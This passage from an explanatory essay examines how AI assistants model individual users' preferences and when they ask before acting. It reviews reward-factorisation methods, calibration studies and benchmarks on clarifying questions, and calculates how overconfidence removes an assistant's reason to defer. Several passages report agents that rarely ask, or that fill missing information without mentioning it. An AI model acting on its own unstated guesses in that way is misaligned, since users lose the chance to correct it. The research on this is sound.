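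Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. In one version of the method, the answer itself accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 percent when they trained on the two parts separately. They then scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution of scores. The best version scored the harmful answer higher on 13 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one, compared with 25 percent for ordinary training.

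The learned spread has two shortcomings as a guide to whether to ask. It counts a single person's inconsistency as hidden context too, which mixes τ with s, so an assistant relying on it could ask about matters on which people are merely careless. It also describes the population without showing where any one user falls within it.

### Learning one user's weights

Several recent methods do try to locate the user. They describe her reward for an answer as a weighted sum of shared scores,

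r(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + w₂φ₂(answer) + …,

where each φ might measure something like formality or length, and each w is how much this user cares about it. Developers learn the φ functions from many people's comparisons, labelled by person, and then freeze them. A new user's comparisons only have to determine a handful of weights, instead of a whole reward model.

Three teams published almost the same version of this idea, known as *reward factorisation*, in 2025. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights to positive numbers that add up to 1, and Barreto and colleagues call the shared functions reward features. Two later methods account for uncertainty about the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic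 Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a bell curve instead of a point. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to infer one user's weights, then blends specialised language models in those proportions.

| Method | Shared | Personal | Comparisons from a new user | What it keeps about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
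| PReF | Base reward functions | Weights | 10–20, chosen to be informative | A point estimate |
| LoRe | Base reward functions | Weights that add up to 1 | About 4, 9 or 50, depending on the test | A point estimate |
| Reward features | Reward features | Weights | 10–50 | A point estimate |
| Variational reward factorisation | Reward functions, each with its own bell curve | A bell curve, which determines the weights | 1–9 in the test of sparse data | A distribution |
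| Bayesian pairwise merging | Specialised models and a fixed prior | Weights | 10–100 | A distribution, but only its mean sets the blend |

PReF has the best evidence from real people. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers each compare 30 pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 comparisons to set each volunteer's weights. The other 15 compared the default answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o with a version adapted to that volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent).

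PReF estimates which weights are still plausible for the user, then shows her the pair of answers on which its prediction could be furthest off. In a test on simulated preferences, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. PReF therefore measures its uncertainty about the user, but it discards that measure when the questions end and passes on a single set of weights. It also penalises large weights, which has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Liu and Zhang credit Evgeniou and colleagues with showing in 2007 that shrinkage in a hierarchical model is equivalent to a penalty of this kind but centred on the population mean. PReF's penalty instead pulls its estimate of a new user towards someone who doesn't care about any of the features, whatever the population is like.

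Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on 500 simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text. With ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70 percent of her choices. Fitting personal weights on top of an ordinary pooled model did no better than using the pooled model alone. Training without labels for who made each comparison apparently loses information needed to personalise the model later.

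They also derive a bound on the error in generalising from the people in the training data to everyone else. The part caused by variation within each person's judgments shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, but the part caused by differences between people shrinks only as the number of people grows. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is therefore lowest when each comparison comes from a different person. A company would still want several comparisons from some people, because it couldn't otherwise distinguish disagreement between people from noise in each person's judgments.

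LoRe predicted new users' choices better than a pooled model in one study but slightly worse in another. Bose and colleagues tested it on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, with an average of fewer than four comparisons from each new user. LoRe predicted 71 percent of these users' remaining choices, against 61 percent for the pooled model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller underlying model, LoRe predicted 59.7 percent and the pooled model 60.2 percent. They also tested both methods and PReF on the most diverse setting of PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. The pooled model predicted 90.5 percent of new users' choices, LoRe 88.6 percent and PReF 81.1 percent. PReF had reached 94.4 percent on the users it was trained on, so it seems to have fitted those users closely at the expense of new ones.

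Variational reward factorisation did better in the same tests, scoring 95.1 percent on PersonalLLM and 61.6 percent on PRISM. It turns each of a user's comparisons into a bell curve over possible preferences and multiplies the curves together, which gives more weight to the informative comparisons, as the hierarchical formula does. It then sets the user's weight on each shared reward function according to how close that function's curve is to her combined curve. During training, a penalty keeps users' curves near the population's, which helps most when there is little data. On PRISM, the method led its best competitor by 1.9 points with one comparison per user, a larger lead than with three to nine.

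Calibration improved more than accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and its actual frequency fell from 8.4 percentage points for the pooled model to 2.7. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the gap was narrower than the pooled model's with 100 training comparisons per person but slightly wider with 150. Lee and colleagues didn't report calibration for LoRe or PReF, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping a distribution and how much from personalising at all.

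Shen and colleagues used simulations to test whether their method estimates its uncertainty accurately. Their 90 percent intervals for a user's weights contained the true value 88.9 percent of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2 percent after 25. But they drew the simulated users from the same prior that the method assumes, so the result shows only that the calculation is accurate when the prior is right. They would need data from real people to test whether the prior fits them.

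A point estimate of a user's preferences gives an assistant no reason to defer, as in the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues. Personalising an assistant with PReF or LoRe could therefore help it guess what Alice wants without giving it any more reason to check with her.

### When the population should count for more

The argument for a strong prior, meaning one with a narrow spread, is that evidence about individuals is scarce and noisy. Lee and colleagues note that PRISM's participants have fewer than six conversations each on average. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people's consistency across occasions exceeds 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Many of the tests above used simulated users who never contradict themselves, so learning a real person's preferences may take more comparisons than those tests suggest.

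The numbers from the survey example show what the population contributes. With μ = 1 and both τ and s equal to 2, the average squared error of three ways of estimating a user's preference is as follows:

| Reports from the user | Population mean only | Her reports only | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.129 |

After one report, using the population data halves the error. After 30 it makes almost no difference.

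The table assumes that the assistant knows τ. If the assistant is wrong by a factor of four, using a spread of either 0.5 or 8, the error after one report rises from 2 to about 3.6. With three reports, the narrow prior gives an error of 2.9 and the wide one only 1.3, because an overly narrow prior keeps giving the user's reports too little weight after the effect of an overly wide one has faded. Once the user has given a few reports, overstating the spread is therefore safer, at least for estimating preferences.

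Sometimes users agree, and a strong prior is then correct. Dong and colleagues compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. For the Reddit summaries, a majority vote matched each of the five annotators' choices 81 to 87 percent of the time, and most personalised methods performed about as well as the pooled one. Fine-tuning a reward model on a single user's preferences also lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests, by up to 20 percent for the datasets with more disagreement. Some of what a model learns from population data, such as whether an argument is valid, isn't a matter of taste.

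### When it should count for less

Averages over users hide which users a model misjudges. Even with the right spread, a hierarchical estimate based on three reports moves a quarter of the way from the user's reports to the population mean. This does little harm to typical users but systematically misjudges unusual ones. In one of the datasets that Dong and colleagues used, a simulated user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The pooled model did poorly for this user, while a model trained only on that user's data did well. A method that combined shared and personal learning had the best average accuracy but only partly protected the minority user.

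Liu and Zhang found a similar pattern in the yogurt data when they compared the hierarchical model with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic prediction tasks. TabPFN doesn't assume that tastes follow a bell curve. For shoppers with 11 to 20 purchases, it predicted 80 percent of later choices, and the hierarchical model predicted 69 percent. They attribute the difference to shrinkage that distorts the estimates for atypical shoppers. Five of the 98 shoppers accounted for about 91 percent of TabPFN's overall lead in the probability it gave to the brands people bought, so the choice of method made little difference for most people. For shoppers with the shortest records, the hierarchical model predicted more choices correctly, 62 percent to TabPFN's 57 percent.

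Tastes also change, but the basic formula assumes they don't. It gives a report from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so after years of reports, an assistant becomes very sure of preferences the user may no longer have. The standard fix is to widen the posterior as time passes. After the three reports in the survey example, the posterior standard deviation is 1. If tastes drift by a standard deviation of 1 in a year, it should be √2 a year later, and the next report should get a weight of one-third instead of one-fifth. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

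Demographic data can sharpen a prior, but usually by less than it appears to. Suppose that the population with mean 1 and spread 2 consists of two equally large age groups, with means of 0 and 2. Learning the user's age group moves the prior's centre by 1 but reduces the spread only from 2 to 1.73, because most of the variation is within the groups. In the group with the higher mean, the action would still harm about one person in eight. Stereotyping someone means using the group's mean and ignoring the spread within the group, which is the standard-error mistake on a smaller scale. Developers who ask a language model what people in some group want run the same risk, and the next section compares such answers with surveys.

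### Distinct groups and unusual people

If a population falls into separate camps, a single bell curve describes it badly. A *mixture* prior uses one curve for each camp. For the earlier action that half of users like and half dislike, suppose the camps centre on +5 and −5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A user reports −2, and the noise in her report has a standard deviation of 2. Under a single bell curve with the same overall mean and spread, the estimate of her preference is −1.7. Under the mixture, she has a 98 percent probability of belonging to the second camp, and the estimate is −4.3.

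The mixture's estimate is more extreme than the user's own report, which is right if the camps are real and she is in one of them. The mixture works less well for a user who is truly indifferent. After three reports averaging 0, the assistant still believes that her value is probably close to either +2.9 or −2.9, and it would take 16 such reports to bring those figures to +1 and −1. Until then, the assistant still has a strong reason to ask her, because it considers a large gain and a large loss equally likely.

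Mixture priors have helped in some tests but not in others. In the yogurt data, neither a mixture nor a more flexible prior that learns the number of groups improved on a single bell curve. When Lee and colleagues replaced their mixture prior with a single curve, accuracy fell on all three of their datasets, by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM and by less than 2 on the other two. In the PersonalLLM setting they used, each simulated user closely follows one of ten reward models, so the groups are built into the data. Researchers still have to check whether real users form such groups for each kind of preference.

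A *heavy-tailed* prior protects people who fit no group. It looks much like a bell curve near the centre but gives far more probability to extreme values. Under the bell-shaped prior from the survey example, three reports averaging −11 produce an estimate of −8, because the estimate moves a quarter of the way from the reports' average to the prior mean, however far apart they are. With a common heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the most probable value is −10.6. For the ordinary user whose reports averaged −2, it is −1.3, almost the same as under the bell-shaped prior. Contaminating the prior, which means mixing in a small share of a much wider bell curve, has a similar effect.

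The modeller must also decide how likely extreme errors are in the user's reports. When her reports are far from what the population data predict, either she is unusual or the reports are wrong. If the prior has a heavier tail than the noise, the assistant will conclude that she is unusual and believe her. If the noise has the heavier tail, the assistant will treat her reports as mistakes and return to the population mean, and the more unusual she is, the closer its estimate will be to that mean.

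## Are current assistants too sure about the individual user?

Language models are too sure about individual users in the few tests that measure this directly. The clearest result comes from one small model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence about the assistants that most people use. Researchers have studied leading models more closely on a related point, whether they ask questions. Many rarely do, but overconfidence is not the only possible reason.

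### Facts, answers and users

An assistant choosing a hotel for Alice might be too sure about a fact, such as whether the windows are soundproof. It might be too sure of its answer, that this hotel fits her request best. Or it might be too sure about Alice herself, such as how much she minds noise. An overconfident prior about her preferences is the third kind of error, but much of the research on calibration concerns the first two.

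Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on multiple-choice exam questions. Before the models were trained as chat assistants, their probabilities differed from their accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. After that training, and in the usual chat format, the gap was about 22 points. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

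These questions have the same correct answer for everybody. A model could be perfectly calibrated on them and still assume that all guests mind noise equally. Chat training may make models too sure about users as well, but the experiments don't test this.

### A direct measurement

The most direct evidence about users comes from Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*. They wanted to give an assistant a reasonable prior before it has data on anybody's choices. They give a language model a description of a decision and a few facts about a user, then prompt it to estimate her trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. These estimates set the centre of a bell-shaped prior over how much she cares about time, cost and so on. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update this prior with her actual choices.

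Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of people's choices, most of them from surveys with hypothetical options. The datasets cover Swiss intercity travel, everyday trips in London, cars in the US and in China, electric cars, beer, and credit cards. They set aside 100 people from each dataset, revealed these people's choices one at a time, and checked how well the updated prior predicted three further choices.

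The language model supplied only the centre of the prior. For the spread, the researchers used a single fixed width, tuned on a separate group of Swiss travellers. They also tried getting the spread from the model itself, both by asking it for a plausible range for each trade-off and by asking it for the trade-offs eight times, with varied wording, to see how much its answers differed.

The table shows log-loss for the Swiss travellers. Log-loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the prior gave to the option the traveller chose. Lower is better, and a prior that splits probability equally among three options scores 1.10.

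| Spread of the prior | Before any choices | After one | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated ranges | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 4 times wider | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.769 | 0.703 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.699 | 0.618 |
| Differences between eight answers | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| Fixed width | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.689 | 0.624 |

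With the model's stated ranges, a traveller's first six choices barely changed the predictions. The typical probability (a geometric mean) of the option she chose rose from 41 to 43 percent, compared with 43 to 54 percent with the fixed width. The researchers had to widen the stated ranges about 16-fold before the predictions improved as fast as they did with the fixed width. The formula for combining population and individual evidence implies that a user needs 256 times as many reports to outweigh a prior that is 16 times too narrow.

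The model's eight answers were also much too close together. They differed because a language model picks its words partly at random, which is unrelated to how much travellers differ. Using the spread of the answers as the spread of the prior resembles the standard-error mistake.

The factor of 16 is only a rough measure of overconfidence. Widening the ranges made the predictions worse before the traveller had chosen anything, but much better later. Arcanjo and colleagues also put a different spread around the language model's estimates, one that a hierarchical model had estimated from about 1,100 other Swiss travellers. With that spread, the log-loss was 0.898 before any choices and 0.615 after six. The ranges widened 16-fold did about as well after six choices but worse at the start, so 16 is probably too much for some of the trade-offs. The original ranges did far worse after six choices,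 so they are clearly too narrow.

A developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed this. After six choices, the option the prior rated most likely was right 70 percent of the time with the stated ranges and 72 percent with the fixed width. The two priors differ mainly in their probabilities, which an assistant needs to decide whether a question is worth asking.

Arcanjo and colleagues also had the language model predict choices directly, without a separate prior. In the electric-car data, it correctly predicted which of two vehicles people chose 49 percent of the time. Its log-loss was 1.16, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both vehicles an equal chance. To score that badly, the model must have put high probabilities on many wrong predictions. This was its worst result, and it did better than equal probabilities on four of the other six datasets.

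The researchers ran these experiments on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, in compressed form and with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They repeated the test of the prior's centre with seven other small models and got mostly similar accuracy. They tested the stated ranges only with Qwen3-32B and only on the Swiss data, so a leading model might state much better ranges.

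### Comparing the model's guesses with surveys

Arcanjo and colleagues estimated how many people a company would have to survey to beat the language model's fixed-width prior. Measured by log-loss, it would take about 6 people for Chinese cars, 10 for Swiss travel and 38 for beer, with the other datasets in between. Measured by accuracy, it would take about 6 or fewer for every dataset except beer, which would take about 65, with a very wide margin of error. A model's guess is therefore useful for a product's first users, but a small survey soon predicts better.

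Very small surveys can also produce overconfident priors. On the Chinese car data, the language model's prior had a slightly worse log-loss than a prior containing no information about what people want. It still beat hierarchical models fitted to fewer than about six people, because those models were badly overconfident. A few respondents give little idea of how much people differ, so a company that replaced the language model's guesses with a few interviews could make its prior worse.

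Telling the language model about the individual improved its accuracy on only three of the seven datasets. Details such as age, income and the purpose of the trip raised accuracy from 56 to 62 percent for Swiss travel and from 47 to 62 percent for London trips, and personal details also helped with beer. For credit cards, where the details were only age, gender and income, accuracy fell from 66 to 63 percent. On the other three datasets, the details made no significant difference. The survey-based priors also gained little from such details, except for London trips and beer. These results fit the earlier point that preferences usually vary more within demographic groups than between them.

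Before a user has made any choices, the language model's prior predicts less accurately than one based on a full survey, mainly because its centre is misplaced. Replacing its fixed width with the survey's spread changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The spread becomes important once the user starts choosing. On the credit-card data, using the survey's spread raised accuracy after 11 choices from 71 to 78 percent, matching the full survey-based prior.

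This comparison doesn't show that the spread is unimportant at the start. It uses a width the researchers had chosen to work well, not the narrow ranges the model stated. It also measures predictions, and an assistant can correctly pick the most likely option while badly misjudging the chance that the user would object to it. The incentive to defer, Δ, depends on that chance before the user has chosen anything.

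### Do models learn from a user's choices?

We would expect an assistant with an overconfident prior to respond too little to what the user does. Some models do, but others respond too much, depending on the task and the model's size.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to 624 simulated users. Each user had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The researchers compared the models with a "Bayesian assistant", a program that starts by treating every possible set of preferences as equally likely and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. They also had people act as the assistant for some of the users.

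The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's preferred flight from new sets of three, where random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The two trained versions of Gemma had extra training on this task.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
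| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models improved little after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. This looks like the effect of a very narrow prior, but a model that can't work out preferences from comparisons would behave the same way.

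A further test, with 500 human participants as the users, suggests that untrained models rely on strong assumptions about what people want. The models predicted these people's choices well from the start but still didn't improve with more rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights. A later article about the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), says that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption serves most users well. But if Alice would rather pay more for a direct flight, she could choose one in every round and still be recommended the cheapest flight next.

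Models learned more from copying the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from copying the correct answers, even though those guesses are often wrong in early rounds. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which weren't part of the training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on correct answers gets no example of how to remain uncertain.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal workings of these trained models. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses recommended the same flight as that assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on correct answers. The researchers then estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and chose flights by applying the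 Bayesian assistant's decision rule to those beliefs. Agreement rose to 78 percent for the model trained on correct answers, so that model had not been using everything it had inferred about the user. Agreement rose only to 86 percent for the other model.

The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses gave the flights it recommended an average probability of 74 percent, which is about right because it was correct 76 percent of the time in the flight experiment. The model trained on correct answers was too confident, averaging 72 percent but choosing correctly only 61 percent of the time. The Bayesian assistant gave its own choices 46 percent, but this is a poor benchmark for the models' confidence. The formula behind it gives similar probabilities to flights of similar expected value, and the assistant's chance of being right in the fifth round is 81 percent.

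Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found both too little and too much confidence in the seven models they tested, which had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network). In the simplest task, a model repeatedly estimated the probability of heads as it saw 100 flips of a biased coin. Starting with no information about the coin, Bayes' rule gives (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so the estimate after six heads in eight flips should be 70 percent. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 50 percent, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100.

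In a second task, closer to an assistant's job, the models saw 50 film ratings, without the film titles, from a user who belonged to one of four types. They had to judge the user's type and predict how she would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the Bayesian one, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap. The largest Llama model did better than the smallest at judging the user's type, with a distance of 45 rather than 61, but worse at predicting the rating, with a distance of 53 rather than 28.

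The Bayesian reference had an advantage in this task because it used each type's full range of ratings, while the models saw only the averages. The distances also don't show whether the models' predictions were too narrow or just wrong. A third task, in which models judged how urgently patients needed care, gives clearer evidence of overreaction. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models misjudged between 54 and 95 percent of the "urgent" cases, often calling them emergencies.

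Almost all the models in the flight and BayesBench experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and some are very small. The results show that language models don't automatically update well on evidence about a user, and that training can help. But these results don't reliably indicate how well the leading models of late 2026 update.

### How often do assistants ask?

More recently, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models ask clarifying questions by giving them 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. Another model scored each response out of ten, deducting four points, for example, if the questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2 percent, and 12 of the older models scored below 10 percent. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81 percent.

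These figures measure the quality of the questions as well as how often models ask. Since every request was missing something crucial, the test also can't detect models that ask too much. Each test was a single exchange in a chat, so the improvement in newer models doesn't show that they ask when they carry out long tasks as agents.

Several 2026 studies of agents found much less asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions for each of three models, which worked on office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when an agent may already have built a lot on a wrong guess.

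Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Users most often left requirements unsaid on tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 asked 12 percent of the time, and no other model asked more than 5 percent of the time. These tasks differ from the office tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

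Agents also asked many poor questions. Of the 609 they asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about things the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the user's requirements. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five did worse. The simulated users contributed to the worse results, because 9 percent of their answers contradicted the task.

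Getting agents to ask more questions is easier than getting them to ask useful ones. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that turned requests into database queries often stopped asking while important ambiguities remained. When the researchers told an agent to ask ten questions, about five addressed real ambiguities, roughly three were about unimportant details, and two were ones the user couldn't answer. *iPrefBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off for agents that operate a phone. Adding a clarification stage helped them complete more tasks but also made them ask more unnecessary questions, some of which they could have answered from the user's history.

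Simply telling a model to clarify may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either clarified on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Beyond expert users* (2026) includes an example of excessive asking, in which a user wanted a simple dress and GPT-5.2 asked eight questions before it looked at the catalogue. It eventually asked 20, including several about pockets, which she had already ruled out.

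An agent can also state its assumptions instead of asking. According to *AgentHabit* (2026), larger GPT and Claude models tend to do this when a request lacks information, while Qwen and Google models often fill the gap without mentioning it. An agent that states an assumption still goes ahead without waiting for a decision, so it isn't deferring, but the user can see the guess and correct it more easily. Users may therefore have a chance to object more often than low rates of asking suggest.

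### Does overconfidence explain why they rarely ask?

Nobody has shown that narrow beliefs about users cause the low rate of asking. The studies that measured beliefs didn't let the models ask. In the flight experiment, for example, the models had instructions to use their best judgment and not to say that they needed more information. The studies that measured asking didn't record how sure the agents were about what the user wanted.

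A well-calibrated assistant also skips a question when Δ is smaller than the burden of asking, so a low rate of asking isn't proof of overconfidence either. To show that an agent asks too little, researchers would have to estimate how much each question was worth to the user, not just count missing details.

Instructions and wording also affect how often models ask. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that required some action, agents asked 78 percent of the time when the user had requested a review first, but 16 percent of the time when the user had told them to act. A good assistant should follow such instructions, and doing so has little to do with how sure it is about the user's tastes. Other effects are harder to justify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 percent for asking in HumanAgencyBench, but almost any addition to the request lowered its score, even a word limit or an instruction to act as a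 helpful assistant, neither of which supplies the missing information.

Models may also detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) argues that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a comparable gap in games such as poker. They used models' internal activity to estimate their beliefs about hidden information, such as an opponent's card. These beliefs were usually more accurate than those the models stated when asked, but the models often failed to choose the best move given those beliefs. Acting on them optimally would have improved the models' results in about 95 percent of games. These games didn't involve user preferences, but the flight model trained on correct answers similarly inferred more about the user than it used.

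How to fix the problem depends on why assistants rarely ask. If their beliefs about users are too narrow, better priors should make them ask more. If they already have reasonable beliefs but don't act on them, better priors could leave them just as unlikely to ask.

An existing method could help to settle this. Tsvilodub and colleagues altered a model's internal representation of what a user wants, for example to make it represent a strong preference for cheap flights. In 77 percent of cases, the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses then responded as that assistant would have, changing or keeping its recommendation as it should. A similar experiment could make a model more or less certain about a user's preferences without changing its best guess, let it ask questions, and measure whether it asks more when it is less sure.

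## How much miscalibration is enough to stop an assistant asking?

A fairly small error can stop an assistant asking. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to users on average, with a true standard deviation of 1, and answering a question lowers that value by 0.01. The assistant will stop asking once its prior is about 1.7 times too narrow. This threshold depends on how much the question burdens the user, the stakes, how much users differ and the shape of the prior's tails.

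Statisticians test how far a conclusion depends on a prior by changing the prior and repeating the calculation. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". *Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Insua and Ruggeri, 2000) describes varying the inputs within a chosen class and checking how much the output changes.

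Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, point out that the same modelling error can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. A bell curve fitted to skewed data may give a good estimate of the average but a very wrong estimate of the chance that a value falls in a particular range. Likewise, an assistant can estimate a hotel's average value well and still misjudge whether to ask first, which is the decision that matters here.

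*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) contains the closest published method to the one used here. It concerns decisions such as whether to fund more medical research. Iskandar finds the lowest and highest value of information across a set of plausible priors and compares both with a threshold. If the threshold lies between them, the conclusion depends on which prior the analyst uses. The calculations below apply a similar method to the off-switch game. For an assistant with a perfect user, the value of information is Δ, and the threshold is the cost of asking. These calculations are original, and no experiment has tested them.

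### Small changes and large errors

The simplest test is to change the prior slightly. With a bell-shaped prior and a perfect user, the rate at which Δ changes with the spread σ is

dΔ/dσ = φ(μ/σ),

the height of the standard bell curve at μ/σ. The rate is highest when the mean μ is zero and the plan could easily go either way. It is tiny when the mean lies many standard deviations from zero.

With μ and σ both equal to 1, the rate is 0.242. Narrowing the prior by 10 percent should lower Δ by about 0.024, from 0.083 to 0.059. The exact value is 0.060. The approximation fails for larger errors, since it predicts that Δ reaches zero at a spread of 0.66, but Δ is still 0.004 at a spread of 0.5.

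The failure is worse when the test starts from an overconfident prior. If the assistant's prior has a spread of 1/3 and the true spread is 1, the rate at its own prior is 0.0044. Extending that rate to a spread of 1 gives a Δ of 0.003, but the correct figure is 0.083, 27 times as much. An overconfident assistant that tested its own prior this way would conclude that the spread hardly matters.

Some established diagnostics have the same weakness. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power α and see how the posterior changes. For a bell curve, this divides the standard deviation by √α. They consider only powers close to 1, and their plots run from 0.8 to 1.25, which changes the standard deviation by about 12 percent at most. Increasing the standard deviation from 1/3 to 1 would take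 a power of 1/9. A flat prior doesn't change at all, so the method would not detect a problem with Rob's hotel prior, which is flat from 0 to 20.

Power-scaling is better at catching priors that are strong by accident. In one test, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave all 13 coefficients the same prior. The method flagged only the coefficient for wrist size. Wrist size varies so little that a prior meant to be weak was strong for that coefficient, and rescaling the priors moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. A developer could run this check on an assistant only after a user has made some choices, because before then there is no evidence for the prior to conflict with.

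Watson and Holmes allow larger changes. They measure the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Among all distributions within a chosen distance C of the current one, they find the one with the highest expected loss. If an assistant with a normal prior acts without asking, this worst distribution has the same standard deviation σ as the prior and a mean lower by σ√(2C).

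At a distance of 0.5, the mean falls by one standard deviation. With a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, the plan's worst-case value is therefore 0, and acting alone looks risky. With a spread of 1/3, the worst-case value is 0.67, and acting alone looks safe. But the correct prior, with a spread of 1, is at a distance of 2.9 from the narrow one, so it falls outside the test's range. Robert and Rousseau (2016) raise this objection to Watson and Holmes's method in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*. They write that a neighbourhood of fixed radius around a very concentrated distribution is very small and probably gives a "fake impression of robustness".

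### Breakdown factors

A more direct test is to keep narrowing the prior until the decision changes. Let c be the cost of asking, measured on the same scale as the value of the plan. The assistant asks as long as Δ is larger than c. With a positive mean μ and z written for μ/σ, it stops when

φ(z)/z − Φ(−z) = c/μ,

with φ and Φ as in the earlier formula for Δ. Solving this numerically gives the narrowest spread at which the assistant still asks. The *breakdown factor* is the true spread divided by that narrowest one, or how many times too narrow the prior must be before the assistant stops asking.

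The table shows the results for a plan with a mean value of 1. A dash means that even a well-calibrated assistant wouldn't ask.

| Cost of asking | Narrowest spread at which it asks | Breakdown factor, true spread 1/2 | True spread 1 | True spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | – | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The breakdown factor is proportional to the true spread of users' preferences. Assistants can therefore tolerate more overconfidence on matters where users differ a lot, such as taste in hotels, than on matters where most users agree.

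Higher stakes do little to keep an overconfident assistant asking. Suppose a question takes ten cents' worth of the user's time and the true spread of the plan's value equals its mean. The breakdown factor, which is how many times too narrow the prior must be before the assistant stops asking, is 1.2 for a plan worth $2 on average, 1.7 for one worth $10 and 2.4 for one worth $100. Making the plan 50 times as valuable only doubles the factor. Even if the time a question takes is worth a millionth of the plan's mean value, the assistant will stop asking once its prior is about 4.1 times too narrow.

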